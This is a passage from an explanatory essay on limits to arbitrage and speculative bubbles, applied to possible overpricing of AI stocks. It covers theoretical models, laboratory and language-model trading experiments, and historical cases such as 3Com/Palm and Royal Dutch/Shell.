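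Managers can also anticipate the danger. In the example, they invest everything only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%. If the chance is 50%, they invest 0.174 and keep the rest in cash. The first price is then lower, at 0.874, but if pessimism does deepen, they use the cash to buy more of the asset instead of selling.

Shleifer and Vishny thought something like this had happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Fund managers who specialized in cheap shares bought heavily as bank shares fell, lost most of their clients' money when the shares kept falling, and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had closed too early to benefit.

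### The same example for a short seller

The model covers only an underpriced asset. For an overpriced one, suppose that optimistic noise traders spend 1 + S and that managers sell the asset short, always keeping a short position equal in value to their capital. With all the other numbers unchanged, the price is 1.10 at date 1 and 1.23 at date 2, and the managers' capital falls from 0.200 to 0.172.

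The short sellers cut their position by 23%, from 0.182 units to 0.140, while the buyers sold less than 4% of their holding. Even if no client withdraws money, the short sellers have to buy back 20% of their position, while the buyers don't have to sell anything. This is because a short position grows as it loses money, so the managers have to cut it just to keep it in line with their capital.

A wider gap between price and value also gives a short seller less incentive than a buyer. As the gap widens, the buyer's certain gain rises from 11% to 31%, but the short seller's rises only from 9% to 19% of the amount shorted. AI stocks have no date 3, when the price is certain to equal value, which makes it much harder to persuade clients to wait.

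### Staying invested and trying to leave first

In both models, the informed investors are too risk-averse or have too little money to correct the price. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), the overpricing lasts even though the informed investors don't mind risk, can wait as long as they like, and together have enough money to end it.

Economists have strong reasons to expect informed investors to correct a price. If everyone knows that a boom will end by a certain day, nobody wants to hold the shares the day before, so everyone sells a day earlier, and so on back to the present. Levin (2006), in teaching notes also called *Bubbles and Crashes*, gives a related result, the no-trade theorem: if all traders are rational and started with the same beliefs, speculative bubbles cannot exist, even when some know more than others.

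Abreu and Brunnermeier avoid both arguments by adding enthusiasts who aren't fully rational and by having informed investors learn at different times that a share is overpriced. At first, the share's price grows faster than the interest rate for good reason. At some unknown moment its value stops keeping up, but the enthusiasts keep the price growing at the old rate. The informed investors discover this one after another, without knowing whether they were early or late. Once a certain fraction of them have sold, the enthusiasts can't absorb any more shares and the price drops to the share's value.

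An informed owner has to decide when to leave. Call the growth rate of the price g, the interest rate r, and the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out β. Staying in earns g − r more than cash, at the risk of losing β. The owner should therefore sell once

crash hazard × β > g − r.

When the informed investors' own selling ends the boom, they all wait equally long after their discoveries, and the crash wipes out

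β = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ

of the price. Here λ is the yearly rate at which booms of this kind lose touch with value, and T is the time it takes for enough investors to find out.

Suppose the price grows by 25% a year, the interest rate is 5% (both continuously compounded) and λ is 0.1. After the price exceeds value, value grows at the interest rate. Informed investors discover the overpricing at different times over four years, and half of them must sell to end the boom, so T is two years. Each investor then stays invested for three months after discovering the overpricing. The crash comes two and a quarter years after the price first exceeded value, and the price falls 36%. If the discoveries are spread over eight years instead, each investor waits about 17 months, the crash comes 5.4 years after the price first exceeded value, and the price falls 66%. If the discoveries are spread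 over a long enough period, informed selling never ends the boom, which continues until an outside cause ends it.

Shorting as soon as one discovers the overpricing is a bad plan in this market. In the four-year version, if an investor discovers it one year after the price first exceeds the share's value and shorts immediately, the price rises another 37% before crashing to 13% below where they sold. With the minimum US deposit, they would have faced a margin call after a 15% rise. The better strategy is to own the overpriced share for a while, as many hedge funds did with technology stocks in 1999.

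In this model, an unexpected public event can cause a crash even if it contains no information about value, because it lets informed investors sell at the same moment. If too few of them sell, the boom continues, and they infer that it is younger than they had feared. Those who sold then buy back, which makes the overpricing less likely to collapse for a time. An event that everyone expects, such as a date on the calendar, has no such effect.

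Abreu and Brunnermeier's model assumes that informed investors can't see each other selling until the price breaks, which is hard to accept because in reality prices and short interest give them some idea. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge that they haven't fully derived the price from people's trades, and expect that a more complicated version would give similar results. The staggered discoveries in the model also represent differences of opinion about when the price rose above value, which investors can still have about a possible AI bubble even though newspapers discuss it constantly. An earlier paper, *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002), showed that uncertainty about when others will act delays arbitrage when positions are costly to hold, as short sales are.

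### Friedman's objection

The classic objection to these models comes from Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that traders who push prices away from value must, on average, buy high and sell low. They lose money to the people who trade against them, so they have less to trade with each year and eventually stop affecting prices.

De Long and colleagues replied that noise traders can earn more than arbitrageurs. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the risky asset, and the risk they create deters arbitrageurs, which keeps the asset cheap. But their buying also raises the price they pay, and they tend to buy most when other noise traders are buying too. Either set of effects can be larger, so noise traders may earn more or less than arbitrageurs. De Long and colleagues also warned that a high average return might come from a few noise traders who become very rich while nearly all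 the others end up poor.

This reply doesn't apply to an overpriced AI stock, because the optimists come out ahead only if the asset trades below its value, so that holding more of it pays. People who pay 120 for something worth 100 should do badly, as Friedman thought, so the overpricing can last only if new optimists keep arriving. De Long and colleagues also find that noise traders never die out if newcomers copy whichever strategy has recently earned more and dividends are uncertain, but dwindle almost to nothing if newcomers also take account of the risk. Such copying could prolong a boom, because the optimists' recent returns look excellent until it ends.

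Shleifer and Vishny accept Friedman's premise. The managers in their model make money on average and usually move prices toward value, but they lose money when prices are moving furthest from value, which is when their trading would be most useful. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the enthusiasts lose to the informed investors, but not until the crash. Friedman's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that the same people can keep a share overpriced for decades, and much weaker against a boom that lasts a few years and draws in new buyers.

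### Could managers arrange steadier money?

A manager who expects clients to panic could ask them to commit their money in advance. Many hedge funds have lock-ups, typically one-year periods when clients can't withdraw. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, added this choice to Shleifer and Vishny's model and tested the result on two hedge-fund databases. After a bad year, funds with better protection against withdrawals recovered faster than comparable funds. There was no difference after a good year, as one would expect if protection matters only when clients want to leave.

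This is good evidence that some managers can get around the problem, though it doesn't show how much the lock-ups contributed. Managers choose their own terms, and in the model those with the riskiest trades choose the strongest protection, so part of the faster recovery may come from the trades rather than the lock-ups. Hombert and Thesmar also note that models of this type explain why assets stay underpriced but not why they stay overpriced.

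Clients worry about being stuck with a bad manager, so they want compensation in advance for accepting a lock-up. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* adds that a manager who turns out to be good will attract plenty of money anyway, so a long lock-up mainly constrains clients when the manager turns out to be bad. In that paper's model, fitted to hedge fund data, lock-ups reduce the limits of arbitrage without removing them, and the average manager of a new fund still forgoes about 1.5 percentage points of return. Lock-ups also don't reliably protect returns. Maier, Schaub and Schmid (2011), in *Hedge Fund Liquidity and Performance*, found that funds with tighter restrictions earned more before the 2008 financial crisis but less during it.

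A one-year lock-up is also brief for a short seller of AI stocks, since Nvidia's eightfold rise took almost two years. A lock-up keeps clients from withdrawing their money, but it does not prevent a broker's margin call. Managers may give up early even when nobody forces them to. Von Beschwitz, Lunghi and Schmidt (2021), in *Fundamental Arbitrage under the Microscope*, examined in detail the trades of hedge funds that both buy and short shares. The funds were skilled at opening positions but closed them too soon, missing about a third of the possible profit.

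### Is there now enough money to correct prices?

John Cochrane asked in 2016 why wealthy families, endowments and pension funds don't buy when hedge funds and dealers have to sell. The lecture notes *Empirical Asset Pricing* (Franzoni, 2026) describe the exchange that followed. Cochrane answered that everyone becomes more cautious in bad times, so there is no large group of patient buyers waiting. Haddad and Muir replied in 2025 that many assets take specialized skill and equipment to trade, and that outsiders enter those markets slowly.

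That reply suits convertible bonds much better than AI stocks. A pension fund that thinks Nvidia is overpriced can sell its shares without borrowing anything or facing a margin call. The limits of arbitrage are therefore weakest for large, widely owned companies, where existing owners could do much of the selling. If one of those companies is badly overpriced, most of its long-term owners must disagree with the skeptic, be waiting to sell, or hold the shares without asking what they are worth.

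More money doesn't remove every mispricing, though. In the simple model of Gromb and Vayanos, which drops the assumption that arbitrageurs know exactly what an asset will pay, the gap between price and expected value is

ασ²(1 − ρ²)u.

Here u is the amount of the asset that arbitrageurs must sell to meet the noise traders' demand, σ² is the variance of the asset's payments, α is the arbitrageurs' aversion to risk, and ρ is now the asset's correlation with the best available hedge. If twice as many arbitrageurs share the bet, α and the gap both halve. A perfectly correlated hedge (ρ = 1) would eliminate the gap. A hedge with a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of it, and that may be the best hedge available for a company whose future depends on an untested technology.

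Evidence from past crises favors Shleifer and Vishny. According to Franzoni, who took part in the research, hedge funds cut their shareholdings by 12% in the sell-off quarters of 2007 and by 31% in those of 2008. Client withdrawals accounted for 43% of the selling, and withdrawals and borrowing together accounted for 78%. The funds also closed short positions, which reduced the selling pressure on shares they thought overpriced. Franzoni also describes a 2007 study by Coval and Stafford of shares that mutual funds sold because clients were leaving. The prices fell by about 8% more than expected and took some 18 months to recover, longer than one would expect if patient money were plentiful. But the size of such effects is disputed. Wardlaw showed in 2020 that the formula for a popular later measure of forced selling included the price fall itself, and that almost no effect remained once this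 was corrected.

A more direct test came from a US pilot program that relaxed the rules on short selling for a nearly random set of shares. In *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020) studied 11 known patterns in returns that standard theories struggle to explain, and found that they weakened among the pilot shares. This shows that obstacles to short selling keep some prices wrong, and that arbitrageurs trade against these errors once the obstacles shrink.

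Some short sellers can correct a price with very little capital. Ljungqvist and Qian's *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small investors who spend heavily on investigating an overvalued company, short its stock and publish their findings. If the evidence is convincing, the owners sell, which corrects the price. Publication also solves the coordination problem in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, because everyone learns the news on the same day. But this strategy requires facts that others can check, such as evidence that a company invented customers. A skeptic who forecasts that AI revenue will disappoint in 2030 has no comparable evidence to publish.

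### Predictions to check against AI stocks

If losses force short sellers out, short interest should fall when an AI stock rises without good news about its earnings, and part of the rise should later reverse. Shleifer and Vishny would expect young funds to cut their short positions most, because their clients have little past success to reassure them. In early November 2026, however, short interest increased even in some stocks whose prices were rising, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The increase looks more like the work of managers who had kept money in reserve, although a couple of weeks is too short a period to tell.

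Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts that well-informed investors will own AI stocks during the boom. Anyone can check this in the quarterly shareholding reports that large US institutions must file, but the reports leave out short positions. A fund that thinks Nvidia is fairly priced would also own it, so the timing of sales is more revealing than ownership. Investors riding a bubble should be trying to sell each stock just before it falls, while those who think the price is fair have no reason to.

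The same model predicts price falls that are out of proportion to the news. A researcher could test this by comparing a fall with the change in analysts' earnings forecasts over the same days. Nvidia's decline in the autumn of 2026 is an obvious candidate, since part of it followed reports about the conduct of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But the test wouldn't be decisive, because investors might reasonably have thought that losing Huang would hurt the company for many years.

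De Long and colleagues predict that prices will swing more than value does and that high prices will tend to be followed by low returns. Testing this requires many booms, and AI has produced only one so far. Shleifer and Vishny's model can be tested by comparing shares within a single boom. They argue that arbitrageurs avoid shares whose prices move a lot independently of other shares, so overpricing should last longest there and those shares should later do worst. Robert Merton's rival theory, which has no noise traders, implies that such shares will earn more, as a reward for the risk. Dozens of AI companies are listed, from Nvidia to small software firms, so researchers can rank their shares by the size of their independent price moves and compare the returns of high-ranked and low-ranked shares over the following years.

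## Laboratory markets in which the true value is known

Nobody can prove that an AI stock is overpriced, because nobody can prove what it is worth. In a laboratory market, the experimenter decides what the shares will pay, so anyone can calculate their fundamental value exactly. A buyer who pays twice that value can't justify the price by the company's prospects, and the only good reason left for paying it is the hope of selling to someone who will pay even more.

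*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the standard design. Traders receive cash and shares and trade with one another for 15 periods, or 30 in some sessions. After each period, every share pays the same randomly drawn dividend, usually 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, which averages 24 cents. After the last dividend the shares are worthless. In a 15-period market, a share's value therefore starts at $3.60 (15 × 24 cents) and falls by 24 cents a period, to 24 cents in the last. The experimenter tells everyone the current value before each period, and traders keep what they earn.

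Prices rose well above value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 experiments. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 such markets in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* (1994) and found that first-time traders typically pushed the price to two or three times value. The boom lasted 10 or 11 periods, and the price nearly always fell back to value by the end of trading. Replacing the random dividend with a fixed one did not significantly shrink the bubbles, so they concluded that traders were unsure about one another's behavior rather than about the dividends.

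Some traders also competed for a prize by forecasting the next period's average price. Their average forecast lagged each price jump by one period and always missed the turning point.

When the same group came back for a third session, it traded close to value. This gives only limited support to the idea that professional investors' experience keeps markets efficient, because small-business owners, corporate executives and securities dealers produced bubbles as large as the students' in their first session. Practice helped when the same people traded the same asset under the same rules, and investors who lived through the dot-com boom have had at most one comparable experience.

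### Letting skeptics sell short

The standard rules forbid short selling, so the bubbles might have formed only because skeptics had no way to bet against them. King and colleagues tested this in 1992 by letting traders short shares if they bought them back by the last period. The table gives Porter and Smith's averages for these markets and some others. Bubble size is the swing in mispricing, which is the highest gap between price and value minus the lowest, divided by the starting value of $3.60. The number of markets is in brackets.

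| Rules | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.21 (19) | 0.75 (4) | 0.10 (3) |
| Short selling allowed | 1.61 (4) | 0.76 (5) | 0.40 (3) |
| Buying with borrowed money allowed | 3.64 (2) | 1.15 (1) | – |
| Three informed traders take part | 0.63 (2) | 0.25 (3) | – |

Short selling increased trading but didn't measurably reduce the bubbles. The estimated effect on the swing was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect on a typical first-session bubble could be anything from a reduction of nearly 30% to an increase of about 20%. Lending money to buyers had a much clearer effect, although the evidence comes from only three markets.

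The informed traders were the closest laboratory equivalent of a skeptic who is right. They were three graduate students who had read the 1988 paper and knew how these bubbles develop. They also saw how many bids and offers were made in each period, which helps predict the next price change. They traded against six or nine people who had neither advantage.

By period 11, the students trading against first-timers had sold all the shares they could, including by selling short. The bubble was about half the usual size but lasted 13 periods instead of nine. The students then had to buy back the shares they had shorted, which kept the price above value in the final period. They did much better against traders who had already been through one such market, and prices stayed near value if the students could sell short. The evidence comes from only five markets, but it suggests that a few informed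 traders can correct a price when the other traders already partly doubt it, and that they run out of shares to sell when the others don't.

Haruvy and Noussair (2006), in *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes*, found that looser limits on short selling lowered prices, which tended to fall below the true value when traders could short many shares. Haruvy and Noussair argue that the price in these markets depends on how many shares traders can short and how much cash buyers have. If so, price equals value only when the two happen to balance. Requiring short sellers to hold cash in reserve, as a broker does, worked about as well as capping the number of shares they could short.

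This may explain the earlier null result, because a small allowance for short selling might do little against buyers with plenty of cash. Later experiments haven't settled the matter. *Margin, Short Selling, and Lotteries in Experimental Asset Markets* (2006) reported milder booms and crashes when traders could sell short and had to buy with their own money, but it's unclear how much short selling contributed. *The effect of short selling and borrowing on market prices*, a 2019 experiment that Noussair co-wrote, varied the two rules separately. Neither had a statistically significant effect, because results varied so much between markets with identical rules.

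A skeptic might take these results as support, since they show that a market open to short sellers can still be overpriced. They also mean that if a price falls once short selling becomes easier, it may have been correct before it fell.

### Buying something that everyone knows is worthless

In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2013) studied an asset that all the players know will never pay anything. Players get the chance to buy it one after another, and a buyer makes money only by reselling it to the next player. Without a cap on the price, no player can be sure of being last.

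A three-player example shows why buying can make sense. Suppose the opening price is 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8 and so on, and each buyer offers the asset to the next player at ten times what they paid. A player offered the asset at 100 might be first, second or third, depending on whether the opening price was 100, 10 or 1. The odds of the three positions are 1 : 2 : 4, so the player is last with probability 4/7. Suppose also that buying puts 1 unit of the player's own money at risk, with a backer supplying the rest, and that a resale earns the player 10. If the later players also buy, buying returns 10 × 3/7, or about 4.3, on average.

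In Moinas and Pouget's classroom version, bubbles usually formed whether or not the price was capped, and players who were less likely to be last were generally more willing to buy. In theory, a cap should prevent bubbles, just as a known end date should prevent a boom, because nobody should buy at the highest possible price, and so nobody should buy at any earlier one. Moinas and Pouget's statistical analysis of the 2013 experiments suggests that players buy anyway because they make mistakes and expect others to, and because they think about how other players behave on average instead of working out what each one knows.

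Brunnermeier and Morgan (2010), in *Clock games*, tested Abreu and Brunnermeier's idea that informed investors delay selling because they learn of overpricing at different times. Each player received a private signal and chose how long to wait before selling. As the theory predicts, players waited less when the signals arrived closer together, and when they could see one another's sales, they rushed to sell after the first one. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* repeated the game with two groups of people, who sold earlier than the theory predicts but came closer to the predicted timing with practice.

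Asako, Funaki and colleagues (2017) found that traders held an overpriced asset for longer when they all had the same information. One would expect the opposite if bubbles arose because traders discovered the overpricing at different times. As traders gained experience, bubbles disappeared in markets with shared information but stayed the same size in markets with unequal information. Staggered discovery may therefore explain why bubbles survive among experienced investors better than it explains why they start.

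### Markets made up of language models

Since 2025, several research groups have replaced the human traders in these markets with language models. Some models produce bubbles like those of human traders, while others price the asset very close to its true value.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets for a share that pays 0.4 or 1 unit per period with equal probability, while cash earns 5%. After 30 periods, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The share is worth 14 in every period, because its average payment of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05 is also 14. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price typically missed this value by about 21 units (root mean squared error). The declining value in the 1988 design therefore can't be the only reason people overpay. In markets of 20 copies of a single model, the error was less than 1 unit for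 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 5 for the older GPT-3.5. When six models traded together, two of the three markets stayed near 14 and the third had a bubble, though a smaller one than people usually produce.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a 20-period version with fourteen models and no short selling. Averaged over all the models, the price rose above 14 and then fell back. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B were almost exactly right, but Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B missed by about 11 units. During bubbles, the models wrote in their trading plans about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Instructions that discouraged these habits shrank the bubbles, and instructions that encouraged them made the bubbles larger, so such results depend partly on the wording of the prompt.

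Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which six participants only make forecasts. The price each period is

(average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate, so the fundamental value is 60. Participants earn points for predicting the price accurately, not for knowing the value, and an error of more than 7 earns nothing. Suppose five of them forecast 500 and a skeptic forecasts 60. The price is then about 409. Had the skeptic also said 500, it would have been 479. The skeptic has brought the price down by 70 and earns no points, because it is still nowhere near 60.

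In an earlier study, human participants produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Of 15 language models, each playing against copies of itself, five produced bubbles and three stayed at or very near the true value of 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

Saxena and colleagues then ran markets that each combined one model that had stayed near 60 with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always produced bubbles. Google's Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60 but soon switched to predicting what the others would predict. It made the price swings worse and earned 536 points a period, while the Qwen copies earned 388. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini moved away from the fundamental value more gradually. It dampened the swings but earned only 320 points, less than Gemini and less than the 406 earned by the Qwen copies in its own markets.

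Mixing models also made the outcome hard to predict. One market combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. A bubble formed in about half of its 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

Even the models that overprice an asset don't reproduce the timing of human bubbles. In markets with human traders, the price took about 16 periods to peak and then about three to halve. With Qwen3-14B, it took about seven periods to peak and then nine to halve. These models are therefore a poor guide to how long a short seller would have to wait. Their training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiments. Newer models had overtaken them by late 2026, and the results may not carry over, since one update to Llama removed a large bubble.

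Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, placed language models in classic herding experiments, in which investors can follow either their own information or the crowd. The models relied on their own information more than people did, although some instructions could make them herd.

### How an AI stock differs from a laboratory share

Participants in laboratory markets can lose an afternoon's earnings, but not a house or a job. Such small stakes could make them careless about value or more willing to bet against the crowd, so it's hard to say which way this biases the results.

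The fixed end date makes it much easier for a skeptic to profit. In the 1988 design, if someone could short a share at $4.80 in period 6, when its value was $2.40, they would owe an average of $2.16 in dividends before buying the share back in the last period. If the price had returned to value by then, they would pay 24 cents for the share and make an average of $2.40, however high the price had climbed before then. An AI stock has no last period, and its short sellers face margin calls. Removing the known end date can also lead to underpricing instead of overpricing. *Experimental Asset Markets with An Indefinite Horizon* (Duffy, Jiang and Xie, 2019) found that assets with no known end date traded on average more than 40% below their value to an investor indifferent to risk.

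Laboratory traders also have no clients, so they don't face the withdrawals that force fund managers to sell in Shleifer and Vishny's model. These experiments therefore probably understate the pressure on a professional short seller.

The biggest difference between laboratory markets and the market for AI stocks is that laboratory participants can calculate a share's value with simple arithmetic. *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets* describes a more realistic design, in which dividends come from the profits of a firm that sells in a second market and is sometimes run by a human participant. Bubbles also appeared in this design. But those traders learned the firm's earnings by the end of the experiment, while investors who disagree about AI revenue in 2030 will have to wait years.

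## Linked securities whose prices contradicted each other

Investors in real markets seldom learn what a share was worth when they bought it, but they can sometimes prove that a price is wrong without forecasting anything. Suppose each share of company A entitles its owner to one share of company B in six months. If the deal goes through, a share of A can't be worth less than a share of B, because it includes one. If A trades at $80 and B at $95, at least one price is wrong, whatever happens to either business. Investors can't tell from this comparison which one is wrong, and both may be too high.

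### 3Com and Palm

The best-known example comes from the peak of the dot-com boom. 3Com, a profitable computer networking company, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public and said it would give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year. The ratio was 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share, according to Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*

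Palm's shares went on sale at $38, touched $165 on their first day of trading and closed at $95.06. A 3Com share therefore included about $145 worth of Palm (1.525 × $95.06), plus more than $10 in cash and securities and a stake in a profitable business. Yet 3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. The implied value of everything 3Com owned apart from Palm was

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63.16 a share,

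or about minus $22 billion in total. That can't be right, because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts and a share is never worth less than zero.

An investor who wanted 100 Palm shares could buy them directly for $9,506, or could buy 66 shares of 3Com for about $5,400 and later receive the Palm shares under 3Com's plan to distribute them to its shareholders. The cheaper option also included a stake in the rest of 3Com. Investors nevertheless held $2.5 billion of Palm shares directly. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times explained the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted for 47 trading days, until the US tax authority approved the plan and 3Com set a date for the distribution.

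If 3Com had canceled the plan, its shareholders would still have owned 95% of Palm through 3Com. A cancellation would not have made the rest of the company worth less than nothing, so the risk of one does not explain the gap.

### Too few Palm shares to borrow

An arbitrageur could buy one 3Com share and short 1.525 Palm shares. This trade required no opinion about handheld computers and had an approximate end date. By the day after the tax approval, the implied value of the rest of 3Com had risen from −$63 to $4, a paper profit of about $67 per 3Com share. The gap was never wider at a later close than on the first day, so an arbitrageur who started then would not have had a loss at any later close, before fees.

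Arbitrage was difficult because Palm shares were hard to borrow. Brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it right after the offering. Small investors owned many of the other shares, which rarely reach the lending market. 3Com had legal and tax reasons not to lend its 95% stake.

Borrowed shares came onto the market slowly. In mid-March, short interest was 19% of the shares sold to the public. It rose to 45% a month later and 148% in mid-July. Short interest can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short sellers supplied more shares, the gap between the two prices closed.

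The borrow fee for Palm reached 35% a year, but Lamont and Thaler used option prices to show that the full cost of shorting was higher. Buying a put, selling a call with the same exercise price and borrowing cash has the same payoff as a short sale. On March 17, with Palm at $55.25, this combination brought in only $39.12 for a position lasting until November, 29% less than selling an actual share. Lamont and Thaler attribute the difference to the fee, the difficulty of finding shares to borrow and the risk that the lender would recall them. At the lower Palm prices implied by options, the rest of 3Com was worth slightly more than zero, so most of the apparent arbitrage profit disappeared.

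Buying puts alone wasn't an easy way to profit either. On March 17, the right to sell Palm at $55 until August cost $19.25. By late July, just before 3Com handed over its shares, Palm had fallen by a third to about $37. Exercising the put then would have brought in $18, so a skeptic who had correctly predicted a large and rapid fall would have lost more than a dollar a share.

Palm's price was evidence against the claim that prices in efficient markets are right, but not against the claim that investors can't easily make money from errors. Lamont and Thaler found 18 cases between 1996 and 2000 in which a parent company sold a small part of a subsidiary and promised the rest to its own shareholders. In six of them, all involving technology companies, the prices were clearly impossible. Six cases from a single boom can't establish how often prices are wrong, but they show that arbitrageurs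 don't always correct even an obvious error.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

Palm's shares were scarce, but shares of Nvidia and other very large companies are usually easy to borrow. A better comparison for these large companies is the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell, which had a Dutch parent company and a British one for most of the twentieth century. Under a 1907 agreement, Royal Dutch received 60% of the group's profits and Shell 40%, so Royal Dutch as a whole should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell.

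In *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, Froot and Dabora (1998) found that Royal Dutch was at times about 35% too cheap compared with Shell and at other times about 15% too expensive. They tested explanations such as exchange rates, voting rights and the timing of dividends, but only differences in investors' taxes could explain any of the gap, and they didn't explain all of it.

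The gap moved with the two local stock markets. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that Royal Dutch traded more in New York and Shell more in London, and that Royal Dutch gained on Shell when New York rose relative to London. Local investors' moods may have affected the prices of the shares they traded most. Froot and Dabora also allow for the possibility that rational investors couldn't move freely between the two markets. For example, Lamont and Thaler mention that funds that tracked the S&P 500 had to buy Royal Dutch, which was in the index, even when Shell was cheaper.

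Arbitrageurs could easily buy one company and short the other, but nothing required the prices to converge by a particular date. In 1997, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made this bet when Royal Dutch was 8 to 10% too expensive. Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed* (2000), reports that the gap had widened to about 22% by the autumn of 1998, when large losses on other trades forced the fund to sell.

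For each $100 of Royal Dutch sold short at a 9% premium and $100 of Shell bought, that widening cost about $12. An investor using only their own money could have absorbed that loss, but a fund with $10 of capital behind the same position would have lost everything. The companies didn't merge into one until 2005, so an investor who waited eight years to collect the 9% gap would have earned about 1% a year before costs.

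De Jong, van Dijk and Rosenthal studied 12 such pairs in *The risk and return of arbitrage in dual-listed companies* and found that simple trading rules earned up to almost 10% a year after adjusting for market risk and costs. Large losses were common along the way because nobody knew when the prices would converge. So a price gap can persist even when betting against it is profitable on average, if the risk keeps most people's positions small.

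A bet against Nvidia carries the same risk of a long wait, but has no linked security to hedge it. Shares of smaller or recently listed AI companies can be harder to borrow, as Palm's were.

### How optimists can set the price

The shortage of shares to borrow explains why arbitrageurs didn't push Palm's price down, but not why anyone paid so much. In 1977, the economist Edward Miller argued that when pessimists can't sell short, the price reflects only the views of optimists. Anyone who thinks a share is overpriced can refuse to buy it, but this affects the price no more than if they had never heard of the company.

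Suppose ten investors value a share at $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $100. Each will buy 20 shares at any price below their valuation. If short selling is possible, each will short 20 shares at any price above it.

| Shares on the market | Short selling | Who ends up owning the shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Impossible | The two most optimistic investors | $80 to $90 |
| 40 | Possible | The six most optimistic | $40 to $50 |
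| 120 | Impossible | The six most optimistic | $40 to $50 |

Investors hold the same opinions in all three rows. The price halves either because pessimists can borrow shares and sell them or because the company's existing owners sell more of theirs. Miller thought that companies with new products and short histories were especially likely to be overpriced, since people disagree about them most. Palm's market price was set by the buyers of just 5% of its shares.

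The example assumes that optimists don't consider why so few people agree with them. Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1987 that if traders are rational and know that pessimists can't sell short, they allow for the missing opinions, and the share isn't overpriced on average. A ban on short selling therefore causes overpricing only if some buyers don't make this adjustment.

José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong added another reason to overpay in 2003: a buyer may hope to resell to someone more optimistic. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $50 today. Next year, each group will change its estimate to $60 or $40 with equal probability, independently of the other, and will trust only its own estimate. Without short selling, the more optimistic group will set the price. The price will be $40 only if both groups become pessimistic, which has a probability of 1/4,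 so on average it will be

¾ × $60 + ¼ × $40 = $55.

Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $50, but next year each group's estimate is equally likely to be $60 or $40, independently of the other's. Ignoring interest, investors will pay $55 for the share today because they may be able to sell it to the other group if that group becomes more optimistic. If next year's estimates are $80 or $20 instead, they will pay $65. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, the disagreement comes from overconfidence, and investors trade more when they change their minds more often about who is right.

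About 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares changed hands each day in the weeks after the offering, compared with 4.5% of 3Com's. These Nasdaq figures are roughly twice the true rate because they include dealers' trades, so the average owner kept Palm for about ten trading days. Lamont and Thaler note that someone who plans to sell within days may not care that a cheaper claim will pay the same amount in six months. But careless buyers would also trade quickly, so the fast trading doesn't prove that Palm's buyers hoped to resell to someone more optimistic.

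### When insiders could sell in 2000

When a company goes public, its founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares for a fixed period, often six months. This agreement is also called a lock-up, but it is unrelated to the lock-ups that hedge funds impose on clients. When it expires, the number of shares available for sale may jump, as in the last row of the table.

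In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued that the internet stock boom ended because lock-ups expired and insiders sold their shares. An unprecedented number of lock-ups expired around the time of the crash in 2000, and insiders sold heavily. In the long run after their lock-ups expired, internet stocks earned as much as 33% less than would otherwise be expected.

This fits Miller's argument, and it means that skeptics can, unusually, know in advance when a constraint on selling will loosen. But buyers knew the dates too, and if they had expected the extra shares to push prices down, they should have refused to pay the higher prices beforehand. Insiders may also have sold because they knew that business was getting worse, in which case the bad news caused prices to fall.

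Most internet stocks, unlike Palm, weren't hard to short. Lamont and Thaler cite an earlier version of Ofek and Richardson's work, which found that shorting them cost an average of only one percentage point a year more than shorting other stocks. In *Options and the Bubble* (2006), Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz found almost no gap between the prices of internet shares and the prices implied by their options, so ordinary investors could have bet against them cheaply. If internet stocks in general were overpriced, it was probably mainly because investors didn't want to short them or weren't allowed to. Only about 30% of US mutual funds were allowed to sell short, and only 2% did.

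### Funds that owned private AI companies

Investors who couldn't buy shares in private AI companies could buy listed funds that held such shares. Two of these, Destiny Tech100 and the Fundrise Innovation Fund, are closed-end funds, which don't have to buy back their own shares at the value of their holdings. Their share prices can therefore move far from that value.

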